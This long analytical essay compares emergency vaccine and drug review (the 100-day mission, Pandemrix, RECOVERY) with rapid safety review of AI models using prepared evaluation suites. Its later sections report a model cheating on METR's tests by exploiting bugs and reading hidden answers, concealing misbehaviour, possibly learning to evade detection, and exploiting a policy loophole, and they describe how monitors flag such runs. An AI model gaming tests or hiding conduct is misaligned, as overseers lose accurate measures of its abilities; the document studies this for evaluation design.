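The disease and the human body limit how fast a trial can go. CEPI's fastest schedule for a Phase III trial that counts infections takes about eight weeks, with only one dose per volunteer. Enrolling thousands of people takes one to two weeks. Researchers then wait at least two weeks for immunity to develop before they start counting infections. Symptoms take at least another week to appear, and cases serious enough for hospital take two weeks more. The analysis takes about a week. A second dose would add about a month, and the trial takes longer if few people are catching the disease.

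The 100-day plan avoids some of these waits by accepting different evidence. Regulators would authorise the vaccine once it had produced a strong immune response, before anyone had shown that it prevents disease. At first they would authorise it only for the people most at risk, while trials continued. This combines an expedited review with a provisional release, but reviewers would be using the immune response as a proxy for protection against disease.

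Some governments tried a version of this in 2020. China authorised Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use on 22 July, 193 days after the sequence came out and one week after the Phase III trial began. Russia authorised its Sputnik V vaccine in August, before its Phase III trial started. Both authorisations came months before the first by a strict regulator. CEPI writes that such early approvals caused no "evident harm". That is weak support for the method, because a few vaccines that turned out acceptably can't show how often regulators would be wrong to rely on an immune response.

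The relevant period for premise 2 is the time from first injection to authorisation. The 103 days that Pfizer and BioNTech spent before the first injection have no counterpart in the grid example, where the AI model already exists. They then took 223 days to reach authorisation, and the plan allows 70. About a month of that saving comes from preparing regulators. Much of the rest depends on earlier data about related vaccines and on accepting an immune response as evidence. Preparation therefore saves a great deal of time, but partly by changing what the review checks, which makes premise 3 (that the faster review still finds what matters) harder to satisfy. AI reviewers have one advantage in that they can test on a simulated substation, whereas a vaccine trial may have to wait for participants to fall ill.

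### A threat that resembles an old one

The 100-day figure applies only to favourable cases. CEPI's estimate depends on whether earlier data on the platform and prototype can replace the early human trials, and whether the final trial can be short. If both are true, as they might be for a new relative of the SARS viruses, 100 days is possible. If only the final trial can be short, CEPI expects 150 to 180 days. If neither is true, it expects 200 to 230 days. For some viruses, the plan may not produce a vaccine at all, just as developers have not yet produced one for HIV.

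The same would probably be true of AI review. A simulated substation built around one manufacturer's controllers would be much less useful if the attackers had broken into a different manufacturer's, and reviewers would have to build part of the test during the emergency.

These timetables are also estimates by people who want the plan to succeed. *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (Saville, Cramer and colleagues, 2022), a *New England Journal of Medicine* article with the same title as CEPI's report, reaches the same broad conclusion, that best practice would help but going further needs a substantial change in method. Its co-authors include Richard Hatchett, who leads CEPI. CEPI acknowledges that its estimated time savings come mostly from interviews with industry experts, not from observing the work, and that it has not fully assessed how much the extra speed would reduce safety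 and effectiveness.

### What each day was worth

If the world had met the target in 2020, the first vaccine would have arrived in April, when it had recorded just over 2 million COVID-19 cases. By December, when the first vaccine did arrive, there had been almost 70 million, according to CEPI's *What will it take?*

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how many deaths the mission would have prevented. They fitted a mathematical model of the virus's spread to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level, in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then ran the model again with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than in reality. In this scenario, each country kept its actual vaccination pace and restrictions.

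In this scenario, 8.33 million fewer people died by the end of 2021 (95% range 7.70 to 8.68 million), or 57% of the excess deaths in the period. The researchers valued the years of life saved at $14.35 trillion. In practice, governments with vaccines would probably have lifted restrictions sooner. When they did so in the model, over the two months after reaching a vaccination target, the earlier vaccine prevented 5.76 million deaths and spared each country an average of 70 days of restrictions.

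These results give a rough value for c, the daily harm from delay in the waiver formula. Dividing the deaths prevented by the 232 days gained gives between 25,000 and 36,000 lives saved per day. By that measure, cutting a review from four weeks to one would save at least half a million lives, though the true figure would vary a lot with the stage of the pandemic. Officials facing numbers of this size might understandably ask to skip a check.

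In the model, the early vaccines are as effective as the real ones, which had been through full trials, and no scenario includes a vaccine that fails or does harm. The researchers also warn that people might have behaved differently with vaccines on the way, and that variants able to evade immunity might have evolved earlier. CEPI funded the work, although the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it.

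### Readiness in 2026

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's fifth *100 Days Mission Implementation Report*, published in January 2026, concludes that the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas".

CEPI and its partners have advanced vaccine research on mpox, Marburg, Nipah and pandemic influenza. Nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet the WHO's standard for a stable, well-functioning system. Rwanda has written the mission's commitments into its national plan for 2026 to 2040 and adapted the scorecard to track research on the diseases that most threaten the country.

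The pipeline of new products looks worse. The new edition, Scorecard 3.0, shows many candidate products stuck in early development, and developers have stopped work on several treatments. The parts of the plan closest to prepared review, such as trial readiness, regulatory readiness and data-sharing arrangements, have made little progress. IPPS also thinks the systems for starting a rapid response have not been tested enough.

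Research funding for tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in the 2024 financial year, and funding for treatments fell most. The previous scorecard had recorded a 58% drop in funding for treatments between 2022 and 2023, as Dzau reports. It also showed that the US government had provided 60% of all the funding between 2014 and 2023, so the mission relied heavily on one country.

That reliance became a problem in 2025, when the United States closed both the vaccine programme Project NextGen and a network of research centres that had been looking for antiviral drugs. It also cancelled more than $700 million for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against bird flu, according to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026). In December CEPI provided $54.3 million for the vaccine's late-stage development, less than 8% of the cancelled US funding.

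IPPS will close in March 2027 unless its founders extend it. In January it listed finding a long-term home for the scorecard among its priorities for the year. CEPI's new five-year strategy starts in 2027. According to its announcement on allAfrica, CEPI plans to give regulators data on vaccine platforms before an outbreak and to test its research networks rigorously.

In October 2026 the WHO's centre for pandemic intelligence set a goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance, allAfrica reports. The mission's 100 days start only when someone recognises the threat, so if an outbreak goes unnoticed for a month, vaccine preparation cannot recover that time.

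### Safety, access and too few regulators

The 100-day plan includes animal studies, run alongside the human trials, and also uses safety data from earlier vaccines on the same platform. Opponents of vaccines object that 100 days is too short to establish safety. Brian Hooker of Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against vaccines, called the plan an "absolute nightmare waiting to happen" in tdefender's *'The Globalists Really Want It'* (2026) and said that there would be no time for animal studies.

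His point about long-term effects is stronger, because nobody could know them by day 100. CEPI's answer is to start with the people most at risk from the disease, require developers to keep collecting evidence, and pursue the goal only with the right safeguards in place. But it reports that safety studies after authorisation vary widely in design and quality, and that poorer countries often lack the means to run them. A rare side effect could go unnoticed for longer in those countries.

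Poorer countries may also wait longer for the vaccine itself. McKinsey reports that by September 2021 only about 3% of Africa's population was fully vaccinated, partly because of export restrictions affecting a major supplier. But CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* argues that speed helps, because the sooner people get vaccines, the smaller the outbreak is likely to be.

The modelling supports that reply up to a point. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of the 8.33 million deaths prevented, and low-income countries for only 0.26 million, partly because their populations are smaller and younger. When Barnsley and colleagues added unlimited vaccine supply and stronger health systems, the number of deaths prevented rose to 11.01 million. Preventing those additional 2.7 million deaths depends on factories, clinics and fair distribution, which faster regulatory review cannot provide.

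The most important objection for AI comes from CEPI itself, which doubts that more than a few regulators, if any, have enough staff to stay in regular contact with many developers and with one another over the long term. The plan depends on that contact because regulators have to study platforms and agree on trial designs years before an outbreak. The FDA ran short of reviewers for coronavirus tests during an emergency, but prepared review also needs reviewers in ordinary years, when it is harder to justify paying them.

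### Paying for capacity between emergencies

The mission is cheap compared with the losses it might prevent. CEPI wants $3.6 billion for 2027 to 2031, or about $720 million a year, and still has to raise $2.5 billion of it. Its announcement puts the average cost of future pandemics at more than $700 billion a year, roughly a thousand times as much. CEPI has an interest in a high estimate because it is asking for the money, but if the true cost were a tenth of that, preparation would still seem well worth the money if it prevented a few per cent of the losses.

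Funders have still cut back. A prototype vaccine may target a virus that never causes an outbreak, and most of the benefit of a successful one goes to people outside the country that paid for it. A minister who cuts the budget saves money this year, while any harm may not come until a successor is in office ten years later, if it comes at all.

Capacity seems to last better when it is in regular use. BioNTech's production equipment was ready in January 2020 because the company was developing cancer treatments, and Pfizer could recruit quickly through ICON because the two already ran other trials together. CEPI wants to give trial sites enough routine work to stay open between outbreaks. It also asks for several kinds of funder and for agreed triggers that release emergency money immediately, so that starting the response on time doesn't depend on any single government's budget.

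AI reviewers would have less trouble staying busy, since companies release new models year-round. The simulated substation is harder to justify, because it might go years without a model to test. A grid operator that also used the substation to train engineers and rehearse repairs would have its own reason to keep it running.

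## Pre-reviewed dossiers and ready-made trials in real outbreaks

The 100-day target is still only a target, but health authorities have used parts of the plan in real outbreaks. European regulators reviewed pandemic flu vaccines years before a pandemic began, and researchers in Uganda had a vaccine trial ready before the outbreak it was meant for. During COVID-19, British researchers started a large drug trial within days, and the US government funded a programme that evaluated home COVID tests for the regulator.

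### A flu vaccine reviewed before the pandemic

Flu vaccines suit advance review because manufacturers update the strains every year as the virus mutates, but keep the recipe and production method much the same. Regulators therefore check the new strains and rely on what they already know about the rest.

In 2003 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, began extending this idea to pandemics. A manufacturer makes a "mock-up" vaccine from a strain that could cause a pandemic, tests it on volunteers and submits the results. If the EMA is satisfied, the European Commission licenses the mock-up for use only in a declared pandemic. Once the pandemic strain is known, the manufacturer puts it into the same vaccine and applies to change the licence. The reviewers then examine the change, having reviewed everything else years earlier.

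The method assumes that people with no immunity to either strain will respond to the new version much as similar people responded to the mock-up, and that they will have much the same side effects, according to the EMA's *Explanatory note on scientific considerations regarding the licensing of pandemic A(H1N1)v vaccines* (2009). The mock-ups contained H5N1 bird flu, whereas the 2009 pandemic came from an H1N1 swine flu virus. The EMA's *Questions and answers on vaccines for the H1N1 (‘swine flu’) pandemic* (2009) shows that in July 2009 the agency expected the swap to have no major effect on safety, because yearly strain changes in seasonal vaccines had not had one.

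Scientists identified the virus in April 2009, and the WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. The EMA read the manufacturers' data in two-week cycles over the summer. Manufacturers filed the strain changes on 22 September. Two days later, the agency's committee recommended two vaccines, GlaxoSmithKline's (GSK's) Pandemrix and Novartis's Focetria. The Commission authorised both on 29 September, a week after filing and 110 days after the WHO's declaration. Baxter's Celvapan followed on 6 October.

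Two other vaccines went through an emergency procedure that shortens a full assessment from 210 days to 70. They were not authorised until March and June 2010, according to the EMA's *Pandemic report and lessons learned* (2011). The mock-up route was faster, though the one-week figure excludes the rolling review carried out over the summer. The agency doubted it could have finished much sooner, given how long manufacturers need to produce a vaccine.

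The reviewers still checked how each manufacturer made and tested its vaccine. They did not wait for conclusive trials of the H1N1 versions, as the EMA said waiting would have caused a significant delay. Instead, each company had to study 9,000 people once vaccination began and report side effects monthly.

The old H5N1 data were most limited for some of the people who most needed the swine flu vaccine. Nearly 80% of European swine flu cases were in people under 30, but GSK had tested its H5N1 mock-up vaccine on only 300 children aged 3 to 9 and on nobody aged 10 to 17. The committee suggested the adult dose for the older group. There were also no data on pregnant women.

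### Narcolepsy after Pandemrix

Some of the children and teenagers who received Pandemrix developed narcolepsy, a chronic disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day and often suddenly lose muscle control. The Finnish sleep specialist Markku Partinen suspected a link in December 2009, and Finnish neurologists discussed it in February 2010, according to *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later* (Buonocore and van der Most, 2022). The public heard about it only when Sweden's medicines agency issued a press release in August 2010, long after the vaccination campaigns had ended.

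Narcolepsy was not among the events the EMA had asked countries to monitor. Doctors noticed it because so many children fell ill at once. Partinen, Saarenpää-Heikkilä and colleagues (2012), in *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy*, contacted every hospital and sleep clinic in Finland and found 54 new cases in under-17s in 2010, 17 times the usual rate. Fifty of the 54 had received Pandemrix before their symptoms started.

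Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues (2012), in *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence*, then linked Finland's vaccination and hospital records. They estimated that the vaccine caused one extra case of narcolepsy for every 16,000 people aged 4 to 19 who received it. A meta-analysis summarised in *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines* estimates one case per 18,400 doses among children and adolescents in several countries. Stowe, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*, found one per 34,500 doses after eight years. This risk was higher than an earlier English study had found, because some children had waited years for a diagnosis.

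About 30 million people in Europe received Pandemrix, and more than 1,300 of them are thought to have developed narcolepsy, according to *Pandemrix vaccine*, a feature in the medical journal *The BMJ* (Doshi, 2018). In July 2011 the European Medicines Agency (2011) recommended giving Pandemrix to people under 20 only when seasonal vaccine was unavailable, but maintained that its benefits outweighed its risks overall.

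People still disagree about whether the vaccine alone was responsible. As of 2018, neither GSK nor the EMA accepted that the vaccine had been proved to cause narcolepsy. Buonocore and van der Most, who work for GSK, point out that narcolepsy also rose in China and Taiwan, where people had not received Pandemrix, so infection with the virus may have contributed. But infection alone does not explain the Finnish figures well. Nohynek and colleagues found one new case among some 227,000 unvaccinated young people between the start of the vaccination campaign and August 2010, compared with about two expected at the usual rate.

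The leading theory is that part of the H1N1 virus resembles a brain chemical that helps keep people awake, so an immune attack on the virus can spread to the chemical. If so, the harm came from the strain, the one component that manufacturers had replaced. But the strain can't be the whole explanation, because a multinational study found no increase in narcolepsy after Focetria, which protected against the same virus. Focetria had a different adjuvant (an additive that strengthens the immune response), which had been in a seasonal vaccine since 1997, with more than 45 million doses distributed. The EMA's note cites no comparable record for the adjuvant in Pandemrix.

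Even the combination of strain and adjuvant may not fully explain the harm. Arepanrix, GSK's nearly identical Canadian-made vaccine, had an estimated risk in Quebec of about one case per million doses. A difference between the factories may have mattered, or the studies may not be comparable. Either way, reviewers could not have predicted the harm by assessing the strain and the rest of the vaccine separately.

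### Whether a slower review would have found it

If a side effect strikes one child in 16,000, the chance that a trial with n vaccinated children includes at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/16,000)ⁿ

That chance is about 2% with the 300 children in GSK's H5N1 study. It would have been only 43% even if all 9,000 people in a company's follow-up study had been children. A 95% chance requires about 48,000 vaccinated children. A single case would have proved little, since narcolepsy also occurs without vaccination.

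Such a trial would also have had to last a long time. Stowe and colleagues found that half of the vaccinated English patients waited about 18 months or more from first symptoms to diagnosis. By then the pandemic would have been over. An ordinary review would therefore almost certainly have missed the effect too, so preparing the review in advance was not the reason it was missed.

Closer monitoring might have prompted an earlier warning. According to Doshi, GSK's internal safety reports, disclosed in a lawsuit, recorded 76 serious adverse events per million doses of Pandemrix by late November 2009. By March 2010 the rate was seven times that of GSK's two other pandemic vaccines combined. These figures did not concern narcolepsy specifically, and Doshi notes that they can't show cause and effect. Doctors in some countries may report more events than doctors in others. Still, nobody seems to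 have investigated the difference, and the EMA told Doshi it had no method for comparing reporting rates between two products.

The agency also had trouble interpreting the numbers it did have. *Safety monitoring of Influenza A/H1N1 pandemic vaccines in EudraVigilance* describes uncertainty about how many people had received the vaccines and how common various illnesses were beforehand. Without this information, reviewers can't tell whether 50 reports are alarming or normal.

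The pandemic also turned out far milder than officials had expected. A milder pandemic lowers c, the daily harm from delay in the waiver formula, and so makes further testing easier to justify. But the mock-up procedure started automatically once the WHO declared a pandemic, regardless of severity. The EMA later concluded that the procedure should allow for different levels of severity and include set points for reconsidering decisions. A procedure for provisionally releasing an AI model would need both features, because the officials who let engineers use the model on the first day may be wrong about how bad the attack is.

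### Two trials that started within days

Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus disease, a form of Ebola, on 30 January 2025. Four days later, researchers in Kampala gave the first volunteers an experimental vaccine. The WHO's *Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches today in Uganda* (2025) calls this an unprecedented speed for a randomised vaccine trial in an emergency.

Almost everything was already in place. The vaccine's developer, the non-profit IAVI, had tested it for safety and immune response. Healio's *Health officials launch Ebola vaccine trial in Uganda after outbreak* (2025) reports that the first 2,160 doses were already in Kampala. Gavi's *What it takes to launch a world-first vaccination trial during an outbreak*, an account by people who took part, reports that the team also had approved protocols, signed contracts and ethics clearance. Each of these might have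 taken weeks to arrange, and all could be done without knowing when the next outbreak would start.

Unlike the European regulators, the Ugandan team had not settled beforehand whether its vaccine prevented the disease. Nobody knew, and the trial was meant to test it. The researchers used ring vaccination, offering the vaccine to people around each known patient. This let those at highest risk get it early while the researchers gathered some evidence of whether it worked.

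But the outbreak was too small for the trial to show whether the vaccine works. IAVI (2025) gives a total of 14 cases and four deaths, and the trial vaccinated just over 130 people in 17 rings. Suppose it had instead compared 65 vaccinated people with 65 unvaccinated ones, and that 3% of the unvaccinated fell ill. Even with a perfect vaccine, the result would be about two cases against none. If the vaccine had no effect and two people fell ill, both would be in the unvaccinated group about one time in four. The trial could still add to what was known about safety.

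By contrast, the RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments in Britain had plenty of patients but little preparation specific to the disease. Its researchers drafted the protocol on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later, according to the University of Oxford's *Drug Trials*. Richard Haynes, one of the investigators, told *The Biomedical Scientist* that this would normally take a year or 18 months.

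The trial could start so quickly partly because the drugs were already in use for other illnesses, so their side effects were familiar, and the patients were already in National Health Service hospitals, more than 175 of which took part. The researchers also kept the trial simple. They collected little data, asked for no additional biological samples, and mainly measured how many patients died. They still assigned treatments at random, so they could tell whether a drug was making the difference.

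On 16 June, 98 days after drafting the protocol, the RECOVERY researchers reported that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among severely ill patients by up to a third, according to UKRI's *The RECOVERY trial*. The University of Oxford's *Dexamethasone reduces death in hospitalised patients with severe respiratory complications of COVID-19* reports that they had assigned 2,104 patients to the drug. Earlier that month, they had found that hydroxychloroquine did not benefit hospital patients. Thousands of doctors had been using it without good evidence, each in effect granting a separate waiver.

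Researchers can't learn much from such a simple trial about who benefits most or why. Haynes defended the choice to BioPharma Dive, saying that a more complex trial would not yet have answered its main questions. The outlet also reported criticism of the team for announcing results before releasing the supporting data. More than a month after the hydroxychloroquine announcement, the team had not published even a draft paper. AI reviewers who announce a verdict on the fourth day could face the same objection, especially if they can't publish test results that would help the attackers.

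### A laboratory programme for home tests

In 2020 the FDA was short of both reviewers and evidence for COVID-19 tests. HHS OIG found that the FDA accepted weaker evidence for some tests because developers struggled to get patient samples.

In late October 2021 the US health department announced $70 million to bring more home tests to market, partly through the Independent Test Assessment Program. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, ran the programme with the FDA. Its laboratories tested promising products and gathered the data the FDA needed, so developers no longer had to produce all the evidence themselves. The FDA could still refuse a test.

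By December the FDA had authorised two more home tests, according to Medical Xpress (2021). The FDA describes one, made by SD Biosensor, as the first it authorised based on the programme's data. That authorisation came about two months after the announcement, but this period included the laboratory work as well as the FDA's review, so it can't be compared directly with earlier review times or used to work out how many days the programme saved.

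The programme also had an easier task than the FDA had faced in early 2020. It was meant for tests that companies already made and sold in other countries, according to NIH's *RADx Tech White Paper* (2024). It later took on tests that detect COVID-19 and flu together. NIBIB, the NIH institute involved, counts nine developers and 15 authorised products.

NIH has since looked for home tests that would remain as accurate when new variants of the virus appear. An unchanged test kit can perform worse because the virus has changed. A review of an AI model can similarly go out of date if the people attacking the grid change their methods after the review.

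### How much the new item resembled the old

In all four cases, people saved time by reusing knowledge about something similar. The mock-up files predicted the immune response to the H1N1 vaccines well, and later studies confirmed that the vaccines worked. The files were much less informative about teenagers, whom the Pandemrix trials had not included. RECOVERY used familiar drugs, the American programme chose tests with a record abroad, and the Ugandan vaccine targeted the specific virus that caused the outbreak. These cases don't show that preparation would be as useful for an unfamiliar kind of product.

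The figures also measure different things. The seven days for Pandemrix ran until a decision, while the four days in Uganda and the nine in Britain ran only until the first participant joined the trial. RECOVERY took another 89 days to produce a result on dexamethasone, and the Ugandan outbreak ended before the trial there had enough cases to produce one. In the grid example, a review team that can start testing within an hour may still not finish by Friday.

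### What would have to stay constant in an AI model

The AI equivalent of a mock-up file would be a full review of one version of a model, followed by a short review of each later version. Suppose the company in the grid example had put version 4 of its model through all six weeks of tests in the spring, then offered version 5 during the attack. The reviewers would want to rely on the version 4 results and test only what had changed.

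That would be reasonable if version 5 were the same trained network with a little extra training on control software. If the company had instead trained version 5 from scratch, the two versions might have little in common besides the name. So the reviewers would need the company's records of how it made each version, and some way to verify them.

The software around the model also matters. In the spring, version 4 may only have been able to suggest repairs for an engineer to approve. If version 5 can install repairs directly, old results on bad suggestions are little help in predicting what version 5 might do to a substation. Better planning software can also make an unchanged model more capable, for example by letting it work through hundreds of steps instead of ten.

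The model's use and users would also have to stay the same. A model tested with trained engineers may be less safe with a contractor who doesn't recognise a dangerous repair, much as a vaccine tested on adults may affect teenagers differently. Reviewers should also retest safeguards, such as the model's refusal to help attackers, because extra training can accidentally weaken them.

Even if all of this stays constant, a jump in capability can make the old results useless. Version 4 may have passed a test because it could write a working attack on a substation but refused, or because it tried and failed. In the second case, the pass showed only that version 4 lacked the skill, so it means nothing once version 5 has it. Version 4's refusals may also never have been properly tested, since it had nothing dangerous to withhold.

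A short review therefore has to begin by measuring how much more the new version can do overall. The two parties could agree beforehand that any version scoring more than a set amount above the last one goes back for full review. Without such a limit, they would have to argue during the attack about whether the change was large, as officials may do under the Pentagon's rule that a "substantially" changed weapon needs new approval.

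The manufacturer of Pandemrix could state exactly which strain it had replaced, but the vaccine may still have caused harm through a combination of old and new parts. An AI company knows less about what it has changed. It can list the training it added, but even a short round of training adjusts a vast number of values throughout the network, and nobody can list every behaviour that this changes.

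Reviewers could learn how much this matters by doing both a short and a full review of ordinary updates. They would finish the short review first, then record whether it had missed anything serious that the full one found. Twenty updates without a miss would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate was below about 14%, so a useful record would take time to build. The record would also cover only the kinds of updates already tested. The EMA, for example, had decades of experience with seasonal strain changes, but not with Pandemrix's combination of strain and adjuvant.

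In the grid example, the operator probably wants version 5 because it can do something that version 4 can't. The case for reviewing only the change gets weaker as that difference grows. The minister could ask whether version 4, which has already passed the full review, would be good enough for the most urgent repairs while the reviewers test version 5.

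## Evaluation suites prepared in advance

The reviewers need tests whether they check all of version 5 or only what has changed since version 4. An *evaluation suite* is a prepared set of tests with the software to run them, comparison results and pass marks. A team could build most of this in an ordinary year. But reviewers also need time to work out what the results mean, and a suite helps much less with that.

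### What a suite contains

METR, the non-profit that evaluated OpenAI's o3 model, maintains a suite that measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the suite works. Most of the tasks are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether the model succeeded. A similar task for the power grid might be to repair a planted flaw in a simulated substation without tripping its breakers.

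The suite also needs a harness, or scaffold, which is software that turns the model's text into actions, such as running a program, and returns the results. According to sshh's blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, changing the model, its settings, the harness or the scoring method can change a score dramatically. METR's time-horizon estimates changed when it switched to Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and the one for o3 fell from 94 to 78, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Both changes were within the margins of error, but with a pass mark of 150 minutes, Sonnet 4.5 would have failed on the old harness and passed on the new one.

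Comparison results help reviewers interpret a score. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks under much the same conditions as the models, and it also runs older models. Comparisons with older models can be lost when a suite changes. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated results for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. The grid reviewers would therefore need to save version 4's results, and preferably a working copy of version 4.

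Reviewers also need a method for drawing out a model's full ability, because a poor test set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. Before the main test, METR uses a small practice set of tasks to try out harnesses and fix accidental failures.

Of the parts of an evaluation suite, governments most often lack pass marks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the US Defense Department has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. It proposes a central repository of tests, safety thresholds that apply when the department buys a model, simulations of particular missions, and tests of people and models working together. In one air combat programme, test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Grid engineers might likewise override an AI's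 repair because they didn't recognise it.

Rules written in advance can also give the wrong score to a result that nobody foresaw. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a blog post on that model's documentation, quotes an example from a customer-service test. The model was supposed to refuse certain requests for changes, but it found a loophole that gave customers what they wanted, and this was scored as a failure. Anthropic, the model's developer, praised the behaviour as creative problem solving and had also found that a more explicit policy stopped it. Whoever writes the pass marks for the grid has to decide whether a clever way around an instruction counts as a good solution or a breach.

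The last component is an isolated environment, so that nothing the model does during a test affects real equipment. The table shows how the work for the grid suite is divided.

| Part of the suite | Ready before the model exists | Left until it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Simulated substation, planted flaws, automatic scoring | Tasks for equipment or attacks nobody expected |
| Test software | Harness, logging, reserved processors | Connecting the model and fixing the connection |
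| Comparisons | Engineers' times, version 4's results | New comparisons for any new tasks |
| Drawing out ability | Practice tasks, list of set-ups to try | Trying them on the new model |
| Pass marks | Thresholds, rules for scoring cheating | Judging results the rules did not foresee |
| Isolated environment | Building it and trying to break out | Checking it again after late changes |

### From 30 days to 11

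Suppose a review with no preparation takes 30 days. The figures below are invented, but they show how much time preparation could save.

| Step | Unprepared (days) | Prepared (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | 12 | 1 |
| Arranging access | 4 | 0 |
| Running tests | 6 | 2 |
| Analysing results | 5 | 5 |
| Deciding | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 11 |

The prepared team spends one day adapting its tests to the actual attack. It has already signed the access agreement with the company, and additional processors let it run more tests at once. The review is about 2.7 times as fast (30/11).

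Even if the first three steps took no time at all, analysis and decision would still take eight days. The review could therefore never be more than 30/8, or 3.75, times as fast. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f, the fraction of the original review time that preparation reduces, is 22/30, and s, the speedup of that part, is 22/3, because 22 days of work now take three. As s grows, the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − f), which is 3.75. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. It implies that the best way to spend more money changes as preparation proceeds. In the prepared review, doubling the computing power again saves at most one day, while halving the analysis time saves two and a half.

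An 11-day review would still change the decision in the earlier waiver example, where the 30-day review cost more in delay than it saved. If the 11-day review catches the same 60% of serious defects, it costs $550 million and saves $600 million on average, so it is just worth running. The break-even point is 12 days, so a fault in the test software that adds two days would make the waiver cheaper again.

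METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, which in theory should take about a day. In practice, the software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to examine suspicious runs, so an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR already has its tasks and software before it starts, so preparing a suite in advance would leave much of this delay in place.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a larger project, followed a similar pattern. It assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window lasted four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March, but METR didn't publish the report until 19 May, nine weeks later. A team facing an emergency would work faster, write less, and deal with one company instead of four.

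Preparation alone would not be enough to finish the review in the grid example in four days. Adapting the tests would take one day and running them two, leaving one day for analysis and a decision. Reviewers could read results as they arrive, as medicines regulators do in a rolling review, but that would save at most the two days the tests take to run. They would also have to test fewer things or find a much faster way to analyse the results.

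### One model, three scores

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows why analysis is hard to hurry. METR summarises a model's results as a *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

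P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human t hours, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is one half.

METR (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating runs.

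| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the suite can measure |

METR considers none of these values robust. The lowest value would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

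The values differ so much because the suite has few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 take humans 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which credits the news site The Decoder. Discarding the cheated runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting those runs as successes pushed the halfway point far beyond the longest tasks, where the curve is mostly guesswork.

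Suppose a release gate required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under either alternative rule, but not under METR's usual one. A minister who wanted the model could choose the rule after seeing the scores, so the reviewers should write the rule down beforehand.

However, reviewers can't tell from a written rule what the model can do. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly, so counting the run as either a failure or a success may misstate its ability. Reviewers could fix the bug and run the task again, but that takes days they may not have. A better-prepared suite would include spare versions of its longest tasks.

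METR relied mostly on test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI ability when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research. That judgment may well have been right, but the trend would be weak evidence about a model that the grid operator wants for a new ability.

The cheating would matter for the grid whatever the model's time horizon, because a model that breaks the rules of a test to finish it may also break the operator's rules to finish a repair. METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this, but warned that a later model with a cleaner record might only have learned to avoid detection.

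### Faster analysis with AI

AI models can do some of the analysis. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may involve cheating, and then several people check the flagged runs. METR doesn't give the time saved in its description, but a calculation with invented numbers can illustrate it.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs involve cheating. An automated checker catches 90% of them, missing five, and wrongly flags 4% of the honest runs. People then have 83 runs to read instead of 1,000. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 21 hours instead of 250.

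Five misses by the checker would hardly change the result if they were among short tasks, but they could change the time horizon a lot if they were among METR's five longest tasks, which produce only 30 runs in total. People could read all 30 in seven and a half hours, whether or not the checker flagged them. Automation saves the most reading on short tasks, where each run matters least, so an analysis plan should list which runs people will always read.

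Experiments suggest automated monitors do well under some conditions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August describes tests in which models received clues to the answers. When a model had to reason step by step to use a clue, its written reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so, but easier forms of cheating leave less written reasoning to check.

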